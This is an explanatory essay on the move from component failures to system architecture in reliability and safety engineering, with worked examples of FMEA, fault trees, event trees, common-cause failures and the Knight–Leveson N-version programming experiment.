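# From component failures to system architecture in reliability and safety engineering

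## What changed, and the terms needed to follow it

Reliability engineers study how often equipment fails and how to make it fail less often. Safety engineers try to prevent deaths, injuries, damage and other losses that people will not accept. The two fields developed together because engineers long assumed that machines cause harm mainly when a part breaks, and therefore that better parts make a machine safer.

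Writers in reliability and safety engineering now describe a shift from components to systems, but they use the phrase for two different changes. An engineer can accept one without the other.

The older change is a shift towards analysing how a system's parts are combined. How often the system fails depends on this structure as well as on the parts' failure rates. For example, a plant might have two cooling pumps, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month. If the plant needs both pumps, the chance of losing cooling is about 2 per cent. If it needs only one, and the pumps fail independently, the chance is 0.01 per cent, about two hundred times lower with the same pumps.

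The later change shifted attention to interactions among a system's parts. On this view, a system can cause harm even when every part meets its specification, because the harm comes from how the parts affect one another. Using sturdier pumps or adding extra ones would not prevent such an accident.

A little notation makes the difference exact. A review from the China Aero-Polytechnology Establishment, *The Evolving Paradigm of Reliability Engineering for Complex Systems* (2026), puts the traditional outlook as a formula. If F₁ to Fₙ are the events in which components 1 to n fail, then

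P(accident) = P(F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ)

This is too crude to describe mature practice, because in the plant with a spare pump, one failed pump causes no accident. The move to structure replaces the plain "or" with the combinations of failures that bring the system down. The move to interaction challenges the list itself, because an accident may happen when none of F₁ to Fₙ has happened. Refining the combinations can't bring such an accident into the calculation.

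### Components, faults, failures and hazards

A *component* is a part that an analyst treats as one unit, whether a valve, a software module, an AI model or a person. The choice depends on the analyst's purpose. An engineer laying out a plant treats a pump as a component, while the firm that makes the pump treats it as a system of shafts, seals and bearings. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), the standard usually called MIL-STD-1629A, arranges the possible choices in "indenture levels" from the complete system down to the single part, and the contractor normally decides how far down to go. A system's *architecture* is the arrangement of its components, the connections among them, and who or what controls what.

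A *failure* occurs when a component stops doing what its specification requires. A *fault* is a defect or abnormal condition that can cause a failure, such as a hairline crack or a coding mistake, and it may go unnoticed for years before it does. Analysts who draw fault trees use "fault" more loosely, for almost any unwanted state in the system, including a healthy component acting on a wrong signal. Because failure is relative to a specification, somebody has to write the specification down. The Department of Defense therefore told contractors to state what would count as a failure of each item, in performance figures and allowable limits.

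A component that does exactly what a mistaken specification demands has therefore not failed. Some engineers find this perverse and would call the mistake a design failure. The word can be used that broadly, but if it covers anything that contributes to a bad outcome, every accident involves a failure by definition. Under the narrow meaning, whether working parts can cause an accident remains a question of fact.

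A *hazard* is a system state that, together with some worst-case conditions, leads to a loss. A vessel above its rated pressure is in a hazardous state even if it doesn't rupture and nobody is nearby. Safety engineers focus on hazards because a designer has much more control over the pressure in the vessel than over who walks past it.

### Why a valve can be reliable but not safe

*Reliability* is the probability that something meets its specification for a stated time under stated conditions. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable losses, and it is a property of a whole system in its environment. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose work recurs throughout this subject, illustrates the difference with a valve in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). She argues that an engineer can draw conclusions about the valve's reliability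 by itself, but can't say anything meaningful about its safety without describing the plant around it.

Suppose a valve springs shut whenever it loses power. The designer wants this on the fuel line of a furnace, but on a line that carries cooling water to a chemical reactor, it means a power cut also stops the cooling. The manufacturer can bench-test a thousand of these valves and publish one reliability figure that is equally true of both installations.

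Reliability and safety are different properties, because a component can fail without causing harm or contribute to an accident while working as specified. If the valve on the fuel line sticks shut, it has failed, and the furnace goes out. The owner loses a day's production, but no one is hurt. The valve on the cooling line, however, may meet its specification by shutting during a power cut and still cause the reactor to overheat. A more reliable valve would not prevent this, since it would shut under the same conditions.

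Reliability is a matter of how well a system's behaviour matches its specification, while safety is a matter of whether its outcomes include losses. A plant can meet every requirement in its specification and still poison a river that the specification doesn't mention. The distinction is not simply between parts and wholes, since reliability can also be stated for an entire plant.

A plant that met a complete specification, one that ruled out every unacceptable loss, would in principle be safe. Leveson argues in effect that designers of tightly connected systems, especially those that contain software, cannot count on writing such a specification because they can no longer consider all the states the system might enter. She calls safety an *emergent property*, one that arises when components interact within an environment and that nobody can determine by examining the components separately.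 The strength of this argument depends on the system. For a domestic boiler, designers may well be able to write a specification that covers the serious losses.

### From military electronics to accident theory

The field grew out of military electronics. During and after the Second World War, armed forces adopted radios, radar and guidance equipment faster than manufacturers could make them reliable. *The Evolution and Practical Applications of Failure Modes and Effects Analyses* (Dussault, 1983), a survey for the US Air Force, attributes the study of how parts fail to this gap. The 2026 review dates reliability engineering as a formal discipline to the 1950s and attributes its start mainly to the high failure rates of military electronics and aerospace systems. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table in which engineers list each way a component can fail and the effects of that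 failure, came out of this period.

Fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of smaller events that can cause it, came from the Minuteman nuclear missile programme. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson of Bell Laboratories, working with A. Mearns, and begins the history in 1961. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from about 1963, cites a Bell Telephone Laboratories report of 15 September 1962 as the work that introduced the idea, and a later Boeing guide to using fault trees in aircraft design also gives 1962. Both dates can be right if the method was invented in 1961 and the report followed in 1962.

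In 1969 the US Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-882, a standard for system safety programmes. The standard mattered as much for giving safety its own programme, alongside the one for reliability, as for its contents. The 1980 FMEA standard reflects this separation by citing one military standard for reliability programmes and another for system safety. In it, the department describes FMEA as an essential reliability task that also provides information for safety work.

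The Reactor Safety Study combined probabilities on a much larger scale, using fault trees and related diagrams to estimate the risk to the public from commercial nuclear reactors. The US Atomic Energy Commission issued a draft in August 1974, and the commission's successor agency completed the study in 1975.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies connect their parts in such complicated ways, and with so little room for error, that the connections themselves will cause accidents. Leveson credits him with the term "system accident" for a loss that arises from interactions among components. She contrasts this with a "component failure accident", in which she includes multiple and cascading failures. Her 2004 paper turned the idea into STAMP, a model for engineers in which accidents result from inadequate control over how a system behaves.

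### The disputed origin of FMEA

It is uncertain when FMEA began, and textbooks and training courses disagree about the date. In *75 Years of FMEAs*, Barsalou (2024) counts from 1949 but notes that both the year and the responsible organisation vary from author to author. Some credit the Ford Motor Company with creating the method in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then. Others credit NASA or date the method to the late 1950s. The case for 1949 usually rests on a US military procedure from that year, MIL-P-1629.

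The Department of Defense's later standard, MIL-STD-1629A, does not settle the matter. Its cover lists two documents that it replaces, a naval standard from November 1974, also numbered 1629, and another from June 1977, but none from 1949. Given the shared number, the standard probably derives in some way from an earlier procedure, but the number does not show how much of the modern method that procedure contained.

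Testimony from the period is also less helpful than it looks. In his thesis, *A Study of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (1977), the US Air Force captain Potts drew on a review of more than 700 articles, papers and books. He reported that no military standard, manual or pamphlet explained how to do an FMEA, even though the Air Force required one on every major purchase. But he had missed the naval standard of 1974, so his failure to find an older document is only weak evidence against the 1949 date.

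Dussault's statement that engineers formalised the FMEA worksheet in the 1950s is more reliable. It is consistent with a military origin in the late 1940s or the 1950s, and it makes NASA, which opened only in October 1958, an unlikely inventor. The precise claim about 1949 may be true, but supporting it requires the text of the original procedure, not another citation of the title.

### Why "replacement" is the wrong word

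The Minuteman documents show that the move to structure was already well under way in 1963, which contradicts the popular history in which engineers studied parts until systems thinkers taught them to look at the whole. Boeing began with an event that concerned the entire weapon system, an inadvertent launch, and worked downwards from it. In its worked example, an inadvertent launch meant at least the removal of the silo cover and the ignition of the first stage. The analysis covered the missile on alert, the commanded tests, and the equipment for checkout and maintenance, in case a faulty test set left something unsafe behind. Seven contractors analysed their own hardware, and an integrating contractor joined the results into trees for the whole system.

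The same plan did not make the move to interaction, as its ground rules show. Boeing instructed the contractors to treat failures as random and to start from "the system as designed, properly connected and properly operated". One branch of the example tree covers launch equipment that runs through its proper sequence after a false start, so the analysts knew that a working component could contribute to a disaster, but they traced the false start to a fault upstream. The closest they came to a cause without any failure was ordinary noise and crosstalk on the cables, which they had to include under both normal and abnormal conditions. The exercise largely excluded designs that were dangerous even when everything in them worked.

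Other engineers looked for such designs well before 2004. Dussault's survey of sixteen techniques includes sneak circuit analysis, which searches finished circuitry for unintended behaviour that the design itself permits. Current may flow the wrong way along an unnoticed path, a function may operate at an unexpected moment, or a display may show the system's condition ambiguously. Dussault describes it as the only one of the sixteen that examines errors induced by the design. Specialists therefore knew by 1983 that working equipment could contain hidden problems, though they applied this idea mostly to circuits and, by extension, to the logic of computer programs. Perrow and Leveson applied it to operators, managers and whole organisations.

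Dussault also observes that new techniques had mostly been added to the earlier ones without eliminating them, and this pattern has continued in the decades since. The Department of Defense cancelled MIL-STD-1629A in 1998. By then, according to SAE International (2017), a committee from industry, government and universities had already taken on writing an updated FMEA procedure to replace it. Car makers received a new FMEA handbook in 2019. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) appeared while the agency was making more use of probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods used in the reactor study.

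Leveson is a severe critic of this tradition. She argues that a focus on failure events leaves out organisational causes, software errors and how people adapt to pressure, and that extra backup components can even increase risk by adding complexity. But she grants that chain-of-events models work well for failures of physical components and for relatively simple systems. Her own account of accidents still counts component failures as causes, but adds outside disturbances and dysfunctional interactions among components, and asks in each case why the system's controls did not handle them. In the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, for example, a seal did not contain hot gas, and she sees the engineer's task as finding out why the design, the tests and the launch decision all let that happen.

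The 2026 review uses stronger language, calling methods centred on failure "structurally inadequate" for modern complexity. Yet it also describes a field in which each period kept the tools of the last, and it calls the component-focused philosophy still necessary though no longer sufficient. The review claims that accidents without component failures are becoming more prevalent, and supports this with a handful of recent cases from aviation and driving. Cases can show that such accidents happen, but showing that their share is growing would require counting accidents both with and without component failures.

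## Counting component failures and tracing them to the system

An engineer who wants to predict how often a system will fail usually starts with a figure for each component. The commonest is the failure rate, written λ (lambda), which is the chance per hour that a component still in working order will fail. If the rate never changes, the component's reliability over a time t is

R(t) = exp(−λt)

The exponential appears because the same fraction of surviving components fails every hour, as in radioactive decay. A pump with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour has a 92 per cent chance of running for a year (8,760 hours) without failing. Its mean time to failure is 1/λ, or 100,000 hours (more than eleven years), but only 37 per cent of such pumps last that long.

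A constant failure rate also means that a ten-year-old part is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. This is a fair approximation for many electronic parts after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in, but a poor one for bearings and seals.

Much safety equipment stands idle until something goes wrong, so engineers prefer to give its probability of failure per demand, which can be estimated from the failure rate. Suppose a standby pump fails unnoticed at a rate λ of 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and staff test it every 720 hours. A failure can come at any point between two tests, so a failed pump will on average be out of service for half the interval before a test reveals it. The probability that the pump has failed when a demand arrives is therefore about λ × 720 ÷ 2, or 0.01. Testing it twice as often would halve this probability.

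### Series, parallel and the trouble with averages

If a system needs every one of its components, engineers say the components are in series. Provided they fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of theirs:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

A system of twenty parts, each with a reliability of 0.99, has a reliability of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so it fails almost one time in five even though each part fails one time in a hundred. In a system of a thousand parts, each part would need a reliability of 0.99999 for the system to reach 0.99.

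Components are in parallel if any one of them is enough. The system then fails only when all of them do:

R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) … (1 − Rₙ)

Some arrangements fall in between. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for the Finnish nuclear safety programme, describes a system of four pumps, any two of which can supply enough water. The system fails when at least three pumps fail. If each pump has a failure probability of 0.01, the system's failure probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, since there are four ways to choose three pumps from four.

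The parallel formula can make a design look much more reliable than it is. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) illustrates this with two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 10⁻³. The formula gives 10⁻⁶ for the pair. Adding the two probabilities, a method called the parts count, gives 2 × 10⁻³, which is an upper limit because the method assumes that any component failure causes the system to fail.

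They then break down amplifier failures by type. In their example, 90 per cent are open circuits, which leave the other amplifier able to keep the system working. Another 5 per cent are short circuits, and a short in either amplifier disables both. The last 5 per cent belong to 28 miscellaneous modes, which they conservatively count as fatal to the system. One amplifier in ten thousand therefore fails in a way that brings down the system, and with two amplifiers the total is 2 × 10⁻⁴. The spare amplifier makes the system five times less likely to fail than a single amplifier, whereas the parallel formula predicted a thousand times.

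### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA is the systematic version of that last step. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes it in five steps. Analysts divide the system into components, write down what each is for, and list its failure modes with their causes and effects. They then score the risk of each mode and decide what to do about it. The analysis moves up through the system, because an effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the next. For example, if a bearing seizes, the effect is that the shaft won't turn, and the analysts then list "does not start" as a failure mode of the pump.

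The two-pump plant will serve as an example, with two more components that any real version would need. A controller starts both pumps when the plant calls for cooling, and one power supply feeds them. Either pump can do the job alone. The controller's row in the table might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component and function | Controller; starts both pumps on demand |
| Failure mode | Sends no start signal |
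| Cause | Corroded relay contact |
| Local effect | Neither pump starts |
| System effect | No cooling |
| Existing check | Monthly test |
| Severity (1 to 5) | 5 |
| Occurrence (1 to 5) | 2 |
| Difficulty of detection (1 to 5) | 4 |
| Risk priority number | 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 |

The *risk priority number* is the product of the three scores and runs from 1 to 125 on these scales. Teams use it to decide which failure modes to deal with first.

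Multiplying the scores is hard to justify because they are ordinal, meaning that they rank things without fixing the distances between them. On the occurrence scale that Sulaman and colleagues used, a score of 1 stands for a probability of 0.01 per cent and a score of 5 for 50 per cent, so a fivefold rise in the score represents a 5,000-fold rise in probability. If detection is equally hard in both cases, a catastrophe with a 0.01 per cent chance of happening gets the same product as a harmless event with a 50 per cent chance.

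The ranking can also depend on arbitrary labels. Suppose one failure mode scores 5 for severity and 2 in each of the other two columns, while another scores 3 in all three. Their products are 20 and 27, so the second ranks higher. If the team relabels the worst severity as 8 instead of 5, the order of severities stays the same, but the first product becomes 32 and the two modes change places. A scale can also run in the wrong direction. As printed, the detection scale in the 2017 paper gives the highest score to the causes that existing checks are most likely to catch, which reverses the usual convention and would push the most easily caught failures up the list.

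Defenders can reasonably reply that the number is only a prompt for discussion, so long as nobody uses it as a cut-off. The car industry's 2019 handbook replaced the number with an "action priority", which a team looks up from the combination of scores without multiplying them.

A deeper limit is that FMEA considers only one failure at a time. The rows for pumps A and B would each record no loss of cooling, because the other pump takes over, and no row would cover the loss of both. Analysts can tabulate pairs of failures, but a system with 1,000 failure modes has 499,500 pairs, and Vesely and colleagues consider this approach practical only for fairly simple systems. They also warn that the exercise becomes futile once it turns into filling in forms.

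### A fault tree for lost cooling

A fault tree avoids listing every combination of failures by starting from the unwanted event, called the *top event*. The analyst asks what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, until reaching *basic events* that need no further explanation. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all be present.

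Teikari lists eight steps. In the first three, the analyst settles the purpose, chooses the top event, and sets the scope and level of detail before drawing anything. These early choices can exclude accidents from the tree. For example, an analyst who assumes that outside power is always available leaves out every accident that involves losing it.

For the cooling system the top event is "no cooling on demand", and the tree looks like this:

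- No cooling (AND gate)
  - No water from pump A (OR gate): pump A fails, or the controller fails, or the power supply fails
  - No water from pump B (OR gate): pump B fails, or the controller fails, or the power supply fails

Write A and B for the pump failures, C for the controller and S for the power supply. With a plus sign for OR and multiplication for AND, the tree becomes

T = (A + C + S)(B + C + S)

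Multiplying out the brackets gives nine terms, including AB, AC, CB and CC. Two rules of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, shorten the list. An event combined with itself is just that event, so CC is C. And if C alone is enough to cause the top event, then AC adds nothing, since C is already present in it. What remains is

T = C + S + AB

These three terms are the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. Cooling fails if the controller fails, the power supply fails, or both pumps fail.

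Now let each pump have a failure probability of 10⁻² per demand, the controller 10⁻³ and the power supply 10⁻⁴. If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities in it, and the two pumps together contribute 10⁻⁴. The sum is

10⁻³ + 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴ = 1.2 × 10⁻³

or about one failure in 830 demands. Adding the cut sets slightly overstates the answer, because it counts twice the rare occasions on which two of them happen together. Here the error is about 0.02 per cent.

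Skipping the algebra causes a much larger error. Calculating each pump's branch separately gives 0.0111 for each, and multiplying the two gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. That is ten times too low, because the calculation treats one controller as two independent controllers.

The cut sets also reveal which improvements are worth paying for:

| Change | Both pumps | Controller | Power supply | Total | Reduction |
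|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | – |
| Both pumps ten times better | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.101 × 10⁻³ | 8.25% |
| Power supply ten times better | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.11 × 10⁻³ | 7.5% |
| Controller ten times better | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 75% |

The two pumps are the least reliable components in the plant, and their failures would appear often in a maintenance log. Yet making both pumps ten times more reliable barely reduces the risk, while the same improvement to the controller removes three-quarters of it. The controller has this effect because of its position in the system, not because of its properties as a component.

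Engineers have several *importance measures* for this purpose, and these can rank components differently. The Fussell–Vesely measure is the share of the total that comes from cut sets containing a given event. It is 83 per cent for the controller and about 8 per cent for each pump and for the power supply, so the pumps and the power supply appear equally important. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the total would rise if the component were certain to fail. It is about 9 for a pump and over 800 for the power supply. Engineers can use the Fussell–Vesely measure to decide which components to improve, and risk achievement worth to decide which ones to guard against losing. Taking one pump out for repair, for example, makes a loss of cooling about nine times as likely until the pump is back in service.

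This is still ordinary practice. *CSA Tutorial* (2026), training material from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), teaches engineers to use cut sets both to calculate importance measures and to check that they built the tree correctly. A cut set that makes no physical sense usually means that a gate is wrong.

### Event trees and the Reactor Safety Study

A fault tree stops at its top event, such as a loss of cooling, which is not yet a disaster. Analysts draw an *event tree* to follow what happens next. It starts with an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works or fails. Each path ends in an outcome.

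Suppose the plant needs standby cooling once in ten years, the cooling fails with probability 0.0012, and a spray system then contains the resulting vapour 99 times in 100. The frequency of an uncontained release is 0.1 × 0.0012 × 0.01, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year. This holds only if the sprays share nothing with the cooling. If both run off the same power supply, losing it disables both, and the frequency rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per year, roughly nine times as high. Analysts therefore have to combine the fault trees for the branches before they calculate the frequency of a path.

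*Probabilistic risk assessment* joins the two kinds of tree to estimate how often accidents will happen and how bad they will be. Engineers had wanted such a method for reactors long before they had one. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), begins with a 1953 memorandum at General Electric, which ran the Hanford weapons reactors. Its author proposed to break a disaster into a chain of small malfunctions and combine their probabilities. Within eight months the company concluded that it couldn't get realistic answers. It had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and neither its statisticians nor its engineers understood both the reactors and the statistics.

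In the mid-1960s a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe, on average, before a major accident. The commission declined to rely on the estimate.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) was the first successful full-scale attempt. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which took some 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The team used event trees to define thousands of accident paths and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. The estimates used data on pumps, pipes and valves and on mistakes by operators and maintenance staff. The team then combined the possible releases with weather and population figures, which gave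 140,000 combinations.

They estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They had to calculate this figure because there was too little operating experience to measure it. American commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, which would have been unsurprising even if the true figure were one in 500. The executive summary compared 100 reactors with other dangers and found them about as likely as a meteorite to kill a thousand people.

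After Congressman Morris Udall complained about that summary, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. According to Bartel, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) endorsed the method and praised the study for mapping accident sequences. The group also found that the study dealt poorly with earthquakes, fires and human error, and assumed evacuations that went too smoothly. Lewis gave the main objection in an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. He said his group had no reason to think the estimated risk was too high or too low, but was sure that the study had "greatly understated the uncertainty". In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and called the study's peer review inadequate.

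Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape slowly, while the control panel indicated that the valve had closed. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks like this one mattered more than the large pipe breaks on which safety work had concentrated before the study. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* holds that the accident restored the study's credibility.

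The accident only partly vindicated the study. Bartel notes that the team had not identified a sequence in which operators misread their instruments and switched off the pumps they needed, though it had analysed a reactor of a different design. The accident also supports the study's headline figure less well than its ranking. American reactors had by then run for about 400 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time was about 2 per cent, or 10 per cent at the upper end of the study's stated uncertainty, a factor of five either way. One accident can't refute such an estimate, but this one doesn't support it, and it fits Lewis's complaint about uncertainty fairly well.

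Later NRC work with 15 more years of data produced similar results, with somewhat lower estimates of risk. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because the analysts used much the same method. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using risk assessment more widely to complement its older engineering rules. NASA, by contrast, was discouraged from numerical risk assessment in the 1960s, when an early calculation gave a Moon mission an unacceptably low chance of success. It relied on FMEA and other non-numerical methods until the loss of Challenger in 1986.

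### What the calculations take for granted

These calculations depend on the analysts having listed the ways in which a system can fail. Vesely and colleagues say that a complete list is impossible for any system of some complexity, and they show how the omissions come to dominate the risk. An analysis might cover events with probabilities around 10⁻³ and leave out those around 10⁻⁴. If the designers then duplicate everything it covers, the calculated probability drops to 10⁻⁶, but the omitted events still happen at 10⁻⁴, so the system is a hundred times more likely to fail than calculated. A result like 10⁻¹⁶ means that the system will fail in some way nobody considered. The Rasmussen team admitted that it could not prove it had covered every accident sequence, though it thought a serious omission unlikely.

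The failure rates have to be known as well. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the controller fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, its maker would need about 3,000 demands without a failure. Few plants can wait for that, so analysts use figures from similar equipment, which may have operated under milder conditions. For software, people disagree even about what such a figure means. Where the rates are only uncertain, analysts can carry the uncertainty through the tree. The usual method, described in a report for the NRC (1992), is to draw each basic probability at random from a plausible range, recalculate the probability of the top event, and repeat many times. If the controller's figure could be five times higher or lower, the chance of losing the cooling is between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.2 × 10⁻³.

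Multiplying probabilities also requires the basic events to be independent, unless the analyst has modelled the connection. The tree includes the shared controller but not a mechanic's habit of fitting the same seal wrongly on both pumps, and shared causes of that sort can contribute far more than the 10⁻⁴ calculated for the pair. The parts count is crude but safer in this respect, because a sum of probabilities remains an upper limit however the failures are related.

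Finally, the structure has to stay as drawn. Vesely and colleagues point out that a four-engined aircraft with one dead engine is in effect a new system that handles differently, and that with two dead engines there are six possible systems. Maintenance changes the structure too. They describe a system whose hardware has a 10⁻⁶ probability of failing each month. Technicians shut it down for five minutes a month to check it, which makes it unavailable for about 10⁻⁴ of the time, a hundred times more than the hardware does. They suggest that the best maintenance policy may be none, although that assumes the hardware would stay as reliable without it.

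Where these conditions roughly hold, as they do for much well-understood hardware, the methods work well for different jobs. The parts count is quick and pessimistic, so analysts can safely leave out any subsystem that contributes nothing even by that estimate. FMEA is good at finding single failures that disable a system, early enough to design them out. Fault trees cover combinations of failures, and event trees trace the consequences of a failed safeguard. Vesely and colleagues think that most systems don't justify the expense of a fault tree. For the cooling system, an FMEA would have been enough to identify the controller as a single point of failure, but the fault tree was needed to show that the controller contributes ten times as much to the risk as the two pumps together.

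## Redundancy and the failures that backups share

The fault tree's figure of 10⁻⁴ for the chance of losing both pumps rests on the assumption that they fail independently. This assumption first let engineers calculate how much an arrangement of components improves reliability, since each added pump then makes a total loss a hundred times less likely. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, observe that by this reasoning one could build arbitrarily reliable systems from arbitrarily unreliable components. They regard this as mostly a mathematical curiosity, because complete independence rarely if ever occurs.

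Hardware engineers assumed that redundant components fail independently because they took physical deterioration to be the main cause of failure and assumed that components didn't share design faults, as Eckhardt and Lee explain in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). Two bearings made from the same drawing still wear out at different times. But some causes affect every copy at once. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), cite an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

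### The beta factor

In a *common-cause failure*, several components fail from one cause, such as a flooded pump room or a bad batch of bearings. The cooling system's fault tree omits causes like these, though it covers the shared controller and power supply.

The *beta-factor model* is the simplest way to include them. It assumes that a fraction β of a component's failures come from causes that strike all its copies together, and that the rest occur independently. If each pump fails with probability q, then

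P(both pumps fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 10⁻² and β = 0.1, this is 10⁻³ + 8.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1.1 × 10⁻³. The pair's failure probability is about eleven times the value calculated earlier, even though nine in ten pump failures are still independent.

| Identical pumps, any one sufficient | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| Two | 10⁻⁴ | 1.08 × 10⁻³ |
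| Three | 10⁻⁶ | 1.001 × 10⁻³ |
| Four | 10⁻⁸ | 1.000 × 10⁻³ |

A third pump reduces the risk by only 7 per cent, because it does not remove the shared causes of failure. Buying the second pump from another manufacturer might reduce it much more. If that halved β, the chance of losing both pumps would fall to 5.9 × 10⁻⁴.

The plant could get a similar benefit from its test schedule. If staff test both pumps on the same day, every 720 hours, a shared failure goes unnoticed for 360 hours on average. Testing the pumps alternately, one every 360 hours, cuts that average to 180 hours, provided that whoever finds one pump dead checks the other immediately. This roughly halves the contribution from shared causes and requires no new equipment.

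The correction also changes the advice drawn from the fault tree. Adding a basic event for the shared pump failures raises the calculated chance of losing the cooling from 1.2 × 10⁻³ to about 2.2 × 10⁻³, or one failure in 460 demands. Pump failures now contribute slightly more than the controller does. Making the controller ten times more reliable now removes about 41 per cent of the risk, down from three-quarters before the correction.

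The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. Shared failures are rare in any one plant, so engineers have to estimate β from records of many plants, whose layout and maintenance may differ from their own. The model is also crude when there are more than two copies. In the model, a shared cause always disables every copy, but a real one might disable only two pumps out of three, so the model tends to underestimate the benefit of the third pump. More detailed models use separate parameters for causes that disable two, three or more copies, but these are even harder to estimate.

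### Copies of a program

Software fails when an input triggers a fault in the program, not because it wears out. A second computer running the same program on the same input will fail in the same way, so β is effectively 1. Aalund and Paglioni (2025) point out in *Systems Engineering Approach to DfR* that software shared between different products can produce common-cause failures across all of them.

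Identical copies of a program can still protect against some faults that depend on timing, though not against a wrong formula. These faults cause trouble only when the operating system and the other programs are in a particular state, and two computers that run slightly out of step are seldom in the same state. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software. The second copy let the system survive 82 per cent of software failures.

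In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) proposed *N-version programming* as a defence against the remaining faults. Separate teams write N programs from one specification without consulting one another. The programs run side by side, and a voter outputs the majority answer. If three versions each fail with probability 10⁻³ and do so independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

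Engineers soon put the idea to use. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much for too long. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways turned signals red when two programs disagreed. Some advocates also hoped to save money on testing, since the vote would compensate for less reliable versions, and one suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists. These savings depended on the versions seldom failing together.

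### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar data, evaluate fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program.

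This produced 27 versions, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. The researchers ran each version on the same million inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a heavily tested reference program. They counted any discrepancy as a failure.

The individual programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23, including those six, succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and chance can't plausibly account for so large a difference. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

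The shared faults that the researchers first identified all involved versions from both universities, so bad habits picked up at the same university can't be the main explanation. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue when numerical precision is limited. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. In both cases, the programmers had independently found the same part of the problem difficult, and the specification was not at fault.

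Redundancy still helped. The average version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on about 4 in 100,000, making it about seventeen times more reliable. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have been more than 600 times more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues note, however, that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

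### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answered around 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the objections at length. The critics said that the programming was casual, the testing was inadequate, and the task was too small to allow real diversity. They also said that their own experiments, which used a stricter development process, had given different results.

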